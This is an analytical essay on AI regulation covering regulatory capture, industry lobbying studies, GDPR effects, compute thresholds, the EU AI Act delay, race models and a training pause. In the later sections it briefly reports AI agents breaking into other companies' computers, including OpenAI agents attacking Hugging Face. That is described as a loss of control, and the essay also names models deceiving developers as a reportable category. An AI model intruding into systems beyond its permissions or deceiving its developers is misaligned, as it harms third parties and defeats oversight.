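In 1971 the economist George Stigler concluded that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit". A favourable rule is worth a lot to each of a few firms, so they lobby for it, while its cost is spread across millions of people who hardly notice their share. A standard example is a licence that established firms already hold and newcomers have to wait for. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, expects AI law to serve the industry in the same way, with companies such as Google and Facebook shaping the rules meant to restrain them.

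Stigler's account leaves out people who campaign from conviction. Another economist, Bruce Yandle, added them in 1983 with a story about American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, also welcomed them because they closed legal sellers for a day each week. A politician could do what both groups wanted while citing only the Baptists' moral arguments.

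The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists. The comparison doesn't imply that they are dishonest or that their cause is bad. Sunday drinking may have done real damage whether or not bootleggers profited from the ban. Yandle's story helps to explain how a law passes, but it can't be used to judge whether the law is worth having. The bootleggers in the story want the ban, so it fits AI only if large companies are asking for strict rules.

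Groups other than AI companies could also act as bootleggers. Ball worries more about lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies, whose work AI threatens. If there were a powerful AI regulator, they might persuade it to require that a licensed professional review whatever an AI system produces in their field. That would also be regulatory capture, but it would hurt AI companies of every size.

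### What companies use their influence for

Research on AI companies' political influence finds plenty of it, though mostly in the opposite direction from the one Stigler's theory would suggest.

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, define capture as a policy against the public interest that results from industry influence. This definition excludes bad laws that industry didn't influence and good laws that companies lobbied for. In early 2024 the researchers held 17 interviews with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and foundations, none of whom then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed each interviewee a table of ways to influence policy and asked which ones mattered most in AI.

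Interviewees brought up agenda-setting in 15 of the 17 interviews. Companies set the agenda when they tell officials that regulation would mean losing the race with China, or when they publish their own safety practices, which give lawmakers a starting point. Interviewees discussed direct advocacy in 13 interviews, and influence over academics, who often depend on companies for money and computing power, in 10. In nine, they discussed information management, such as OpenAI's decision to disclose less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models.

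Most of the interviewees who worried about capture expected it to produce weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them were doubtful. One said that regulatory barriers to entry make no difference when a single training run costs a billion dollars. The other thought AI companies had no market worth protecting because they had not yet sold much. That view was reasonable in early 2024, but the leading companies now have very large revenues to protect.

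A former congressional staffer suggested that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that compliance costs it nothing extra and its competitors have to catch up. SB 53 fits this fairly well, since the leading companies already had safety frameworks. But the law would also be sensible if the frameworks were useful, and nothing in the public record shows which explanation is right.

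Seventeen interviews can show how companies influence policy, but not how much difference that influence makes. Most interviewees did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy. The AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* sorted the ways that companies influence public bodies into 27 patterns and found 249 cases in 100 news articles. All the articles appeared around the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act and three global AI summits. Reporters write about lobbying at such moments, so the count is a poor guide to how common lobbying is at other times. A news report of lobbying also doesn't establish that the lobbying worked.

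Metcalf (2025), in the philosophical paper *AI safety and regulatory capture*, comes closest to expressing the fear that advocates are helping the largest companies. According to the Longterm Wiki's summary, he argues that AI safety is especially easy to capture because the subject is technical, the stakes are high and a few firms hold most of the power. Captured rules could then shut out smaller developers. He also finds the existing proposals for preventing capture inadequate. His argument is a reason to examine each bill closely, but he does not measure how often the harm occurs.

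### Do companies bury regulators in evidence?

Before a US federal agency issues a rule, it normally has to invite and consider public comments. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner warned in 2010 that well-funded firms could submit so much technical material that they gain control of the decision. She called this information capture. AI companies know more about their systems than any regulator does, so they seem well placed to try it.

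Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, studied comments on 40 proposals and requests for information about AI that 10 federal agencies had issued. They removed very short comments and copies from mass campaigns, which left 2,664 of the original 13,698 comments. They then used a language model to identify every source the comments cited and checked a sample of the results by hand.

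In comments of the same length, universities, civil society groups and government bodies all cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did, and universities cited research papers about eight times as often as businesses. Businesses did not rely on their own publications noticeably more than other groups did. Only 38 organisations, including companies, universities and campaign groups, produced 55% of all the citations to a commenter's own work.

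Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone are probably not how industry captures AI policy. That conclusion is reasonable but limited. Wagner was worried about sheer volume, and comparing comments of equal length removes volume from the comparison. The business group also includes firms of every kind, not just AI developers. And the knowledge that gives a frontier company its advantage, such as what its unreleased models can do, wouldn't appear as a citation. The study could not test whether regulators paid attention to the comments, since many of the proposals haven't led to a rule. Earlier research that it cites found that businesses have disproportionate influence over final rules.

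Trade associations, which often represent the same firms, cited legal sources more than three times as often as the firms did. If companies leave the serious legal argument to their associations, a study of the companies' own comments will underrate them. Two experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed thought the largest firms have the most say over what such associations ask for.

### What happened after Europe's privacy law

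The best measurements of how a technology law affects small firms come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law on personal data that took effect in May 2018.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, recorded which outside vendors more than 27,000 popular websites used for jobs such as advertising and measuring traffic. A week after the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect, websites' use of these vendors for visitors from the EU had fallen by 15%. Websites were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, so the market became 17% more concentrated, with Google and Facebook gaining the most market share.

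Economists usually measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage market share and adding the squares. If four firms have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the total is 3,000. If the smallest closes and the others divide its customers in proportion to their size, the total rises to about 3,580, an increase of 19%. So a 17% rise is roughly what would happen if the smallest of four competitors closed.

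However, the overall changes in vendor use and concentration had faded by the end of 2018. The effect persisted only among advertising vendors, which regulators watched most closely.

*Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022) tracked more than 110,000 websites from a year before the GDPR took effect to six months after. Every vendor lost business, but Google lost relatively less and increased its market share. Websites not legally bound by the GDPR also cut back on vendors.

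The largest estimate comes from *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), which studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019 and attributed the exit of about a third of the available apps to the GDPR. The number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Many of the apps that left must have had few users, but the drop in new apps may have mattered more. Nobody can tell in advance which new apps will succeed, so if half as many developers try, the public also loses about half of the hits. Using a model of the market, the researchers estimated that the law would eventually reduce the value consumers get from apps by about a third. That figure excludes any gains in privacy. It also depends on correctly estimating what would have happened without the law, which is difficult because almost any app in the store could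 have European users, so unaffected apps are hard to find for comparison.

The GDPR applies to firms of nearly every size. A law with a $500 million revenue threshold would not have covered most of those app developers, so the app study is weak evidence against laws like SB 53. The markets also differ, because thousands of small vendors served European websites, while only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model, whatever the law.

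The results apply much better to laws that cover everyone who uses AI for decisions such as hiring or lending. Ball gives Colorado's 2024 AI law and part of the EU's AI Act as examples of rules that impose paperwork on firms throughout the economy. People worried about catastrophic risk have mostly worked instead on laws aimed at the few frontier companies.

But an exemption may not prevent one harm seen in the website studies, where vendors lost business because their customers dropped them. If a hospital prefers to buy AI from a developer that has passed an official audit, a start-up that is legally exempt from auditing may still lose the sale.

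### Sacks's charge against Anthropic

The best-known accusation came from David Sacks in October 2025, while he was still Trump's adviser on AI. He wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, Bloomberg). He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

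Trump's AI advisor accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture" in reply to a post by Jack Clark, one of the company's founders. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas. A week later Amodei also rejected the charge and stressed how much he agreed with Vice President Vance. Nolan (2025) reports in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Hoffman, who cofounded LinkedIn, also defended the company.

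Sacks was right that Anthropic talks about danger and asks for rules; it had endorsed SB 53 the month before. But that law is unlikely to damage start-ups, since its main duties don't apply to firms with less than $500 million in revenue. Legislators in many states have introduced AI bills that would reach small firms, on subjects from hiring to chatbots, but Sacks offered no evidence in his short post that Anthropic was behind them. He may have meant that Anthropic's warnings encouraged legislators in general. That is possible, but one company's warnings are unlikely to be the main cause of bills about hiring.

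Sacks invests in start-ups, so he had an interest of his own. Wei and colleagues had already noted that companies sometimes accuse others of capture when it suits their business. Sacks's interest doesn't make him wrong, and Anthropic has one too.

He repeated the charge in August 2026 on a podcast he cohosts, after leaving the government. The investor Gavin Baker said on the show that people he trusted had told him of a remark by Amodei, that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. This was hearsay about a remark, and Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) answered the broader complaint by arguing that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. (The DMV is the office that licenses drivers and registers cars.)

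An industry can thrive with very few firms in it, so that answer misses the point. Boeing and Airbus build most of the world's large passenger jets under very strict safety rules, and the jets are extremely safe. The cost of designing an airliner probably did more than the rules to leave only two big manufacturers, and the cost of training models may do the same in AI. Still, Sacks would have a stronger case against requiring a licence to train or release a model than he had against SB 53. A licence would control who may enter the market, while SB 53 mainly requires companies already in it to publish what they do.

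### Two California bills and one from Illinois

In September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both backed two California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405. The companies may be acting as bootleggers, who support rules that benefit them by restricting their competitors, but they would also support bills that were cheap to comply with or simply good.

Some proposals offer AI developers legal protection in return for certification. SB 813 began in 2025 as a plan for the state to authorise private organisations to certify developers, who would then have a defence against some lawsuits. Ball's framework is similar. Developers could choose whether to join, and those that did would be protected from liability when customers misused their models. Several private certifiers would compete under government supervision, so that there would be no monopoly regulator for industry to capture.

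A voluntary certification scheme that protects developers from lawsuits can still hurt small firms, because its benefits grow with a developer's size. Suppose certification costs $2 million a year, and lawsuits over misuse cost a developer $1 million a year for every 10 million users. A developer with 500 million users would avoid $50 million a year in lawsuit costs by joining. One with 5 million users would avoid only $500,000, so it would stay out, and its larger rival would have both the legal protection and a certificate to show customers. These figures are invented, but anyone can make the same comparison for a real bill by estimating how much its legal protection is worth to companies of different sizes.

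AB 1405 started as a plan for a state register of AI auditors. A register could favour large auditing firms, because forms and fees are a greater burden for a nonprofit with a few dozen staff than for a consultancy such as Accenture. Strict conflict-of-interest rules would have the opposite effect, since a large consultancy is more likely to have other business with the companies it audits.

Illinois's SB 315 is the hardest of the three to describe as an attack on start-ups, because its audit requirement covers only developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Even a $50 million audit would cost these developers less than a tenth of their revenue.

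Exempting small firms reduces safety, though. If Ball is right that capabilities become ten times cheaper each year, a firm with modest revenue will soon be able to build something that only the largest companies can build today, and SB 315 would not require anyone to audit it. A threshold based on spending has the same gap. Legislators can close it by covering more firms, but then small firms have to pay to comply. People who think small developers could cause a catastrophe will want wider coverage than people who mainly fear the largest companies.

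### Do large technology companies want regulation?

Ball, who is sceptical of regulators, thinks the technology industry has in recent decades been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats against competition", meaning rules that keep competitors out. He thinks large firms have more often used existing laws to their advantage, and cites the legal scholar Lina Khan's account of how Amazon expanded by working around antitrust law.

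The main exception is Altman, who told the Senate in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most powerful AI models. This was a textbook case of Stigler's theory, since OpenAI was then clearly in the lead, although Altman also said that the rules shouldn't burden small firms. OpenAI later abandoned this position. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047, the California bill on safety testing, as did Google and Meta, and in May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

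Most large AI companies fought SB 1047, though they would have had good reason to support it if they saw safety law as a way to keep out competitors. AI investors and executives have since spent heavily on candidates who oppose such laws. Wei and colleagues add that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. This record fits the form of regulatory capture their interviewees feared, in which companies work to keep the rules weak. AI safety work can still backfire in this way. An advocate who accepts a company's help with a bill is more likely to end up with a law that does too little than with one that crushes start-ups.

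### Having no rules can also help the giants

AI would tend towards a few large firms even without AI laws, because training a model is a large fixed cost. A company that spends $1 billion on training and has 100 million customers spends $10 per customer. A rival with a million customers would spend $1,000 per customer on the same model. A legal duty that costs each company $2 million would add only two cents per customer for the first and two dollars for the second.

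Waiting may also make capture worse. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) gives capture and economic lock-in as reasons to consider regulating early. As AI companies grow, they gain more power to lobby, and customers who have built their business around one company's model find it harder to switch to another. A legislature that waits five years could face a stronger industry with fewer firms. Dickinson also fears that large companies will write the rules, but he would therefore rather have few new rules and let courts apply old ones, such as those on fraud and negligence. His approach gives lobbyists fewer new rules to influence, but a lawsuit usually comes after the damage, which is little help against a catastrophe. Long lawsuits are also a fixed cost, which large companies can afford more easily.

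It isn't clear that everyone should want more companies at the frontier. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, having fewer teams usually lowers the chance of disaster, so someone who mainly fears a careless race might accept some entrenchment. Someone who mainly fears that a few executives will hold too much power would not, and neither would someone who wants AI to advance quickly and expects new firms to bring the best ideas.

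## Can AI rules come too early or aim at the wrong thing?

Legislators who regulate AI before the industry becomes too powerful must act before anyone knows much about the technology. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described this dilemma in 1980. When a technology is new, society can steer it fairly easily but can't tell what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people have built businesses and habits around the technology. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his conclusion that by then "control has become costly and slow".

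An early AI law might restrict something harmless or fail to address the real danger, and legislators may then feel they have dealt with AI. Collingridge advised making decisions that are easy to correct, keeping several technical options open, and avoiding dependence on a few very large, specialised installations. Frontier AI has nonetheless come to depend on such installations.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, compares his dilemma with several decades of experience and finds that societies often manage new risks quite well. A new kind of engine may still emit familiar pollutants, so regulators know what to measure. Engineers couldn't reliably calculate the chance of a nuclear disaster, but there were few plants, competent organisations ran them, and nearly everyone agreed that the plants needed strict controls. Regulators could therefore insist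 on several layers of protection without fully understanding the risk.

The article groups AI with nanotechnology and cloning, which are harder to regulate because each name covers many loosely related activities. Legislators who tried to ban cloning and stem-cell research drew clumsy boundaries, and researchers soon found ways around them. Training a frontier model is a narrower activity than "AI", and only a few companies can do it, so in that respect it resembles running a reactor. Unlike reactors, though, models get ten times cheaper every year and can be copied onto a hard drive.

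### What the opioid laws got wrong

80,000 Hours cites the American opioid laws of 2016 and 2018 to warn that the most obvious AI rules today may not address the threats of the next decade, though its summary simplifies the history.

Yearly deaths involving opioids rose from 33,100 in 2015 to 54,700 in 2024, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *The Opioid Crisis* (2026). In 2024, 89% of them involved synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl. A popular state policy was to keep prescription databases so that doctors could spot patients collecting too many pills. The studies the office reviewed consistently found that these databases reduced prescriptions, misuse and opioid-related deaths. However, some people who could no longer get pills may have turned to heroin, which is more dangerous.

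Besides targeting prescriptions, Congress widened access to addiction treatment in the 2018 law, as the Congressional Research Service's *Public Health and Other Related Provisions in P.L 115-271* explains. About three-quarters of federal opioid funding in 2019 went to treatment, recovery and prevention, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center (2020). Treatment can help people addicted to fentanyl as well as those addicted to painkillers.

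Fentanyl was already a problem before Congress finished legislating. Deaths from synthetic opioids rose 10% in 2018, the year the second law passed. When the figures came out, Inside Health Policy quoted a medical adviser who warned politicians not to abandon the issue just because they had passed a law.

The prescription rules mattered less as illegal drugs began causing most of the deaths, while the money for treatment remained useful whichever drug people took. Legislators writing AI laws face the same choice. They can regulate an easily measured feature of today's models, or something closer to the harm, which is usually harder to define.

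### Training compute as a legal boundary

The feature legislators have mostly chosen is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For a language model, a common estimate is 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and *D* is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

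The EU's AI Act presumes that a general model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶, as President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI did before Trump revoked it. The model in the example would fall under the European rule but not the Californian one.

There were good reasons to choose this measure. In 2023, developers got more capable models mainly by training them with more compute. Developers can also calculate how much compute a model will need before training starts, when there is no finished model to test. A training run of that size costs many millions of dollars, so universities and most start-ups fall below the threshold.

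Then companies found other ways to improve their models. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason step by step before answering. Its answers improved when it had more time to reason, and the computation it uses to answer doesn't count as training. Developers also got better at training small models on the output of large ones. The AI researcher Nora Belrose had predicted some of this in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023). She expected developers to respond to a pause by exploiting loopholes in the legal definition of a frontier model, for example by using fewer parameters more efficiently. She also expected existing models to get stronger as cheaper hardware let them try many ideas and check their own work.

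DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, roughly matched o1 on many tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek built it on a base model that uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the formula above, training that base model took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the Californian one.

This weakened the thresholds but didn't make them useless, because the largest companies' main models are still far bigger than R1. Legislators had also allowed for mistakes. The European Commission can change the threshold or apply the duties to a model that falls below it. SB 53 counts later training as well as the first run, and it requires a state agency to recommend updates every year. But neither law counts the computation a model uses to answer questions. A compute threshold is a reasonable way to decide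 which models to examine first, but a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. If legislators treat a model below the threshold as safe, they make the mistake that the medical adviser warned about after the second opioid law.

### Europe's postponed duties

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT came out. The proposal sorted AI systems by what people would use them for, with the strictest duties for "high-risk" uses such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. A chatbot that can do either of those things, and also write poems, doesn't fit that plan well, so legislators added separate duties for general models during the negotiations. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, warn that detailed rules for a new technology can freeze early assumptions into law. The Commission's original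 plan came close to doing that, but legislators changed it before it became law.

The duties for general models began in August 2025. Most of the high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, a year later. On 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk duties were due to start, an amending law called the Omnibus came into force. It postponed the two dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It also banned AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

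People explain the delay differently. The Commission stressed that the technical standards, which would tell companies how to comply, weren't ready. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause, complaining that the rules were unclear and overlapped. That September, Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister who wrote a report on Europe's economic weakness, said the EU should pause the high-risk stage until it better understood the drawbacks. Corporate Europe Observatory, which tracks lobbying in Brussels, blamed pressure from large technology companies.

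The late standards are the best-documented cause of the delay. European standards bodies missed their 2025 deadline for finishing them. Haste was partly to blame, since legislators had fixed the dates before anyone had written the standards. It is harder to tell how much lobbying mattered, because the companies that wanted a delay also had a good argument for one.

The delay leaves job applicants and borrowers without the protections for another 16 months. It may also make the next deadline less credible, because companies that spent money preparing for August 2026 have learned that they could have waited.

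### When does a rule help in an AI race?

Legislators can also get the timing wrong by misjudging how close developers are to the prize they are racing for. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models this with a time scale, which the race model of Armstrong and colleagues lacks.

Developers in the model must complete *W* steps to win a large prize, *B*, and they share a small benefit, *b*, at each step. Acting safely reduces a developer's payoff at every step. An unsafe developer avoids that reduction and moves *s* times as fast, but with probability *p* it suffers a disaster and loses everything it has gained. If a regulator catches it, it earns nothing for that step. Some developers start out safe and then copy whatever their rival did last. Over time, developers imitate the most successful ones, and Han and colleagues calculated which behaviour would spread.

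If a race is short, the prize matters far more than the benefits along the way. We can set the value of such a race at 1 for each of two developers when both are safe. If both are unsafe, they finish *s* times sooner but keep their winnings only with probability 1 − *p*, so the race is worth *s*(1 − *p*) to each. When *p* is greater than 1 − 1/*s*, the pair is better off if both are safe.

The behaviour that is best for the pair may not be the one that spreads. An unsafe developer facing a safe one takes the whole prize, worth 2*s*(1 − *p*), and the safe one gets nothing. The behaviour that spreads is the one with the higher total payoff against both kinds of opponent. Safe developers get 1 against a safe opponent and 0 against an unsafe one, while unsafe developers get a total of 3*s*(1 − *p*). So safety spreads only when *p* is greater than 1 − 1/(3*s*).

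These two formulas divide short races into three zones:

| Speed of an unsafe developer | A safety rule does harm if the chance of disaster is | A safety rule helps if it is | Developers are safe without a rule if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | below 17% | 17–72% | above 72% |
| 1.5 times | below 33% | 33–78% | above 78% |
| 2 times | below 50% | 50–83% | above 83% |
| 3 times | below 67% | 67–89% | above 89% |

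Suppose unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones but face a 60% chance of disaster. Two safe developers each get a payoff of 1, and two unsafe ones each get 0.6. But a developer who skips safety while its rival stays safe gets 1.2, so both end up skipping it, and a rule requiring safety would make both better off. If the chance of disaster is only 20%, two unsafe developers get 1.2 each, and the same rule would leave each of them 0.2 worse off. With more than two developers in the race, the rule helps over a wider range of cases.

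In a long race, where the prize is too distant to matter much, the advice can reverse. Developers may be more careful than is good for them as a group, and Han and colleagues conclude that policy should then encourage risk-taking. That conclusion depends heavily on the numbers they chose. Two safe developers share a benefit of 4 at each step, and each spends 1 on safety, which is half of their income. If nobody checks on them, they do better by skipping safety whenever the chance of disaster is below 50%. If safety cost 0.2 instead of 1, that threshold would fall to 10%.

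A bigger limitation is that the model measures social welfare by what the developers earn. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which a disaster hurts the other racers, but in both versions nobody outside the race has anything to lose. Suppose a disaster also did outsiders ten times as much damage as a developer earns in a safe race. With a speed of 1.5, safety would then be better for everyone together once the chance of disaster passed about 4%, instead of 33%. Someone who thinks AI could kill people outside the race will find very few cases in which a safety rule does harm. The model also treats speed as a benefit in itself, which people who want more time for safety research would dispute.

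### Would a pause make things worse?

The strictest early rule would be a temporary ban on training more powerful models. In March 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Belrose wrote her essay against a pause later that year. Her case rests partly on compute overhang, the computing power that accumulates unused while developers hold back training and allows a sudden jump in capabilities when they resume.

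Most pause proposals would stop the training of large models but not the design of better chips. Belrose noted that the computing power a dollar buys had doubled about every 2.5 years. At that rate, a dollar would buy 16 times as much after a ten-year pause, and developers could use all the added computing power as soon as the pause ended. She thinks nearly all the risk of catastrophe from AI that pursues the wrong goals comes from sudden jumps in capability, because people need time to notice and correct what a new system does wrong before a much more powerful one arrives.

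A simpler case shows how overhang works. Suppose the compute in the largest training run normally grows fourfold a year. Governments then impose a two-year pause. Developers now have less reason to buy chips, so the compute available to them only doubles each year during the pause.

| Years from the start | Largest run without a pause | Largest run with a two-year pause |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
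| 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 | 64 | 16 |
| 4 | 256 | 64 |

The first run after the two-year pause is four times larger than the last one before it. If developers normally start a new largest run every six months, each is only twice as large as the one before, so the pause doubles the size of the jump. It also delays a 64-fold increase by one year, from three years to four.

The result depends on what developers do during the pause. If they keep building data centres as fast as before, the first run after the pause is 16 times larger and there is no delay, which is the outcome Belrose fears. If they stop expanding and only the chips improve, at the rate she gives, the jump is about 1.7-fold and the delay is about 1.6 years. Her argument is therefore much stronger against a long pause, or one that lets companies stockpile chips, than against the six months in the open letter. The arithmetic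 leaves out better training methods, which researchers could keep developing with small models and which would make the jump larger.

A government could also end a pause gradually by raising the permitted size of training runs a little each year, but Belrose doubts that it would manage this. She expects the countries that paused to face growing pressure as others caught up, and then to lift the restrictions in a hurry. She also predicts that the least careful researchers would join companies in countries without a pause, in some cases by working remotely. People who favour a pause answer that large data centres are few and hard to hide, so governments could control them at least as easily as nuclear material. This would work only if all the main countries took part, and Belrose thinks they won't. Even if they did, she believes that any world authority strong enough to enforce a pause could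 become a permanent tyranny.

Her other main objection is weaker now than it was in 2023. She argued that a pause would leave alignment researchers with nothing more powerful to study than GPT-4, which she thought developers could already align fairly well. She also thought the field had achieved little before 2020, when it had no general models to experiment on. But if a pause began now, researchers could study models that have broken into other companies' computers, behavior that is a much more serious problem than any GPT-4 presented.

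Belrose and her opponents agree that gradual improvement in AI is safer than sudden improvement, but disagree about whether governments could run a pause well enough to avoid a sudden jump. For people who want AI's benefits as soon as possible, the year of delay in the table would be a drawback even if the pause went perfectly.

### The cost of waiting

Carvão and colleagues write that both sides of the debate over timing appeal to the history of the internet. People who want to hold off on AI rules credit the light regulation of the 1990s with making online commerce possible. People who want to act sooner blame social media, which governments left largely alone for two decades, for damage to mental health and democracy.

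Waiting to regulate works best when a society can repair the damage afterwards. Americans put millions of dirty cars on the road before they began to clean them up, and pollution controls eventually caught up. *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts this as a success only if nature can tolerate the delay without a sudden or irreversible collapse. An employer can stop using a biased hiring program and compensate the people it harmed, but society could not repair the damage in the same way if an AI system helped someone start a pandemic.

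AI's rapid progress also makes a given delay more harmful. METR estimates the length of task that an AI model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put GPT-5, released in August 2025, at about three and a half hours, though a later correction reduced such estimates by up to a fifth. A model METR evaluated in March 2026 reached at least 16 hours, the most that METR's current tasks can reliably measure. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) estimated that a similar measure was doubling about every four months. Europe postponed its high-risk duties by 16 months. If the four-month doubling continued over that period, AI could handle tasks 16 times as long by the end. These are mostly software tasks, so the figures are highly relevant to rules about hacking but of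 little relevance to hiring or lending.

Because New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later than California's SB 53, only California's law was in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

California's law was in place before the attack on Hugging Face but may not have covered it. The law requires a developer to report a loss of control over a model if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack caused neither. OpenAI would have had to report it only if it fell under another heading, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The legislators who wrote that definition in 2025 were thinking of physical harm, but the first big incident was a break-in. They can now correct the definition by amending a few words, while a state that waited for such an incident would still have to write and pass a law.

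## Can campaigning for AI safety provoke a backlash?

Campaigning for AI safety can make it harder to assemble majorities, such as the one needed to amend California's law. Companies that feel threatened may organise and start funding candidates. One party may adopt AI safety as its cause, which gives the other a reason to oppose it. If one safety group behaves badly, politicians may stop listening to the rest.

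Each of these effects needs its own evidence. Companies fight costly rules whoever proposes them, so a lobby that appears after a campaign wasn't necessarily a response to it. Evidence of when the lobby's founders made their plans would help, as would knowing whether other industries built similar lobbies without facing a safety movement. To show that an issue is becoming partisan, pollsters would have to ask supporters of both parties the same question before and after a campaign and find a growing gap. Damage to reputation is easier to test, because researchers can tell some people about one group's conduct, tell others nothing, and then ask everyone's opinion of a different group.

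A campaign that provokes a backlash may still win more than it loses, and people who think safety laws hold back useful technology may welcome the backlash.

### SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered AI models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. It would have required their developers to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, co-sponsored the bill, so safety advocates helped start the fight over it.

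California's Senate approved the bill 32–1 in May. Over the summer, several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, joined Andreessen Horowitz and most of the large AI companies in opposing it. The Senate passed the amended bill 29–9 in August. Governor Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it in September.

SB 1047 seems not to have created a permanent lobby against AI safety, which would have been worse than opposition to one bill. In December 2023, two months before Wiener introduced the bill, Ben Horowitz had already announced that his firm would support candidates who favoured technology and oppose those who wanted to choke it off. A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which kept the published safety plans but dropped the yearly audit. A milder bill might have passed in 2024 and left room to add audits later, but the fight over SB 1047 may also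 have made SB 53 look moderate.

### Biden's executive order

Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The order had required developers of the largest models to share safety test results with the government. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND, which Open Philanthropy funded, helped draft the order, so opponents had some reason to connect it with the AI safety movement.

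Trump objected to Biden's AI order mostly for reasons unrelated to catastrophic risk. He talked about censorship when he promised in December 2023 to cancel it, and the Republican platform of July 2024 said it "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI development. The order also covered civil rights and discrimination, and Trump revoked dozens of Biden's other orders on the day he revoked this one. He would very probably have revoked it even if it hadn't mentioned catastrophic risk. Safety advocates lost the testing requirement because it depended on an order that the next president could cancel with a signature, though Congress wasn't offering them a law instead.

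### The push to override state laws

Preemption means using a national law or order to override state laws on the same subject. In 2025 Republicans in Congress added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to Trump's tax and spending bill. *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025) reports that a state passing an AI law would have lost access to $500 million in federal funds. Seventeen Republican governors opposed the moratorium, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Since then, supporters of preemption have had to make larger concessions or narrow their demands.

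| Date | Proposal | Limit on the states | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Budget bill | No AI laws for ten years | The Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| December 2025 | Trump's executive order | Lawsuits and loss of broadband money over "onerous" laws | Agencies had missed key steps by May 2026 |
| June 2026 | Draft Great American AI Act | No laws on how developers build models for three years | Its authors split it into separate bills |
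| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | No new duties on risk transparency, audits or incident reports | Its Democratic co-author is rewriting it so that stricter state laws survive |

Technology companies would have had a strong reason to want preemption even without a safety movement. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to the trade group CCIA (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, which CCIA simply assumes. *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) lists the main subjects of the state bills as algorithmic discrimination, workplace surveillance, deepfakes, privacy and consumer protection. Only a few bills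 dealt with catastrophic risk.

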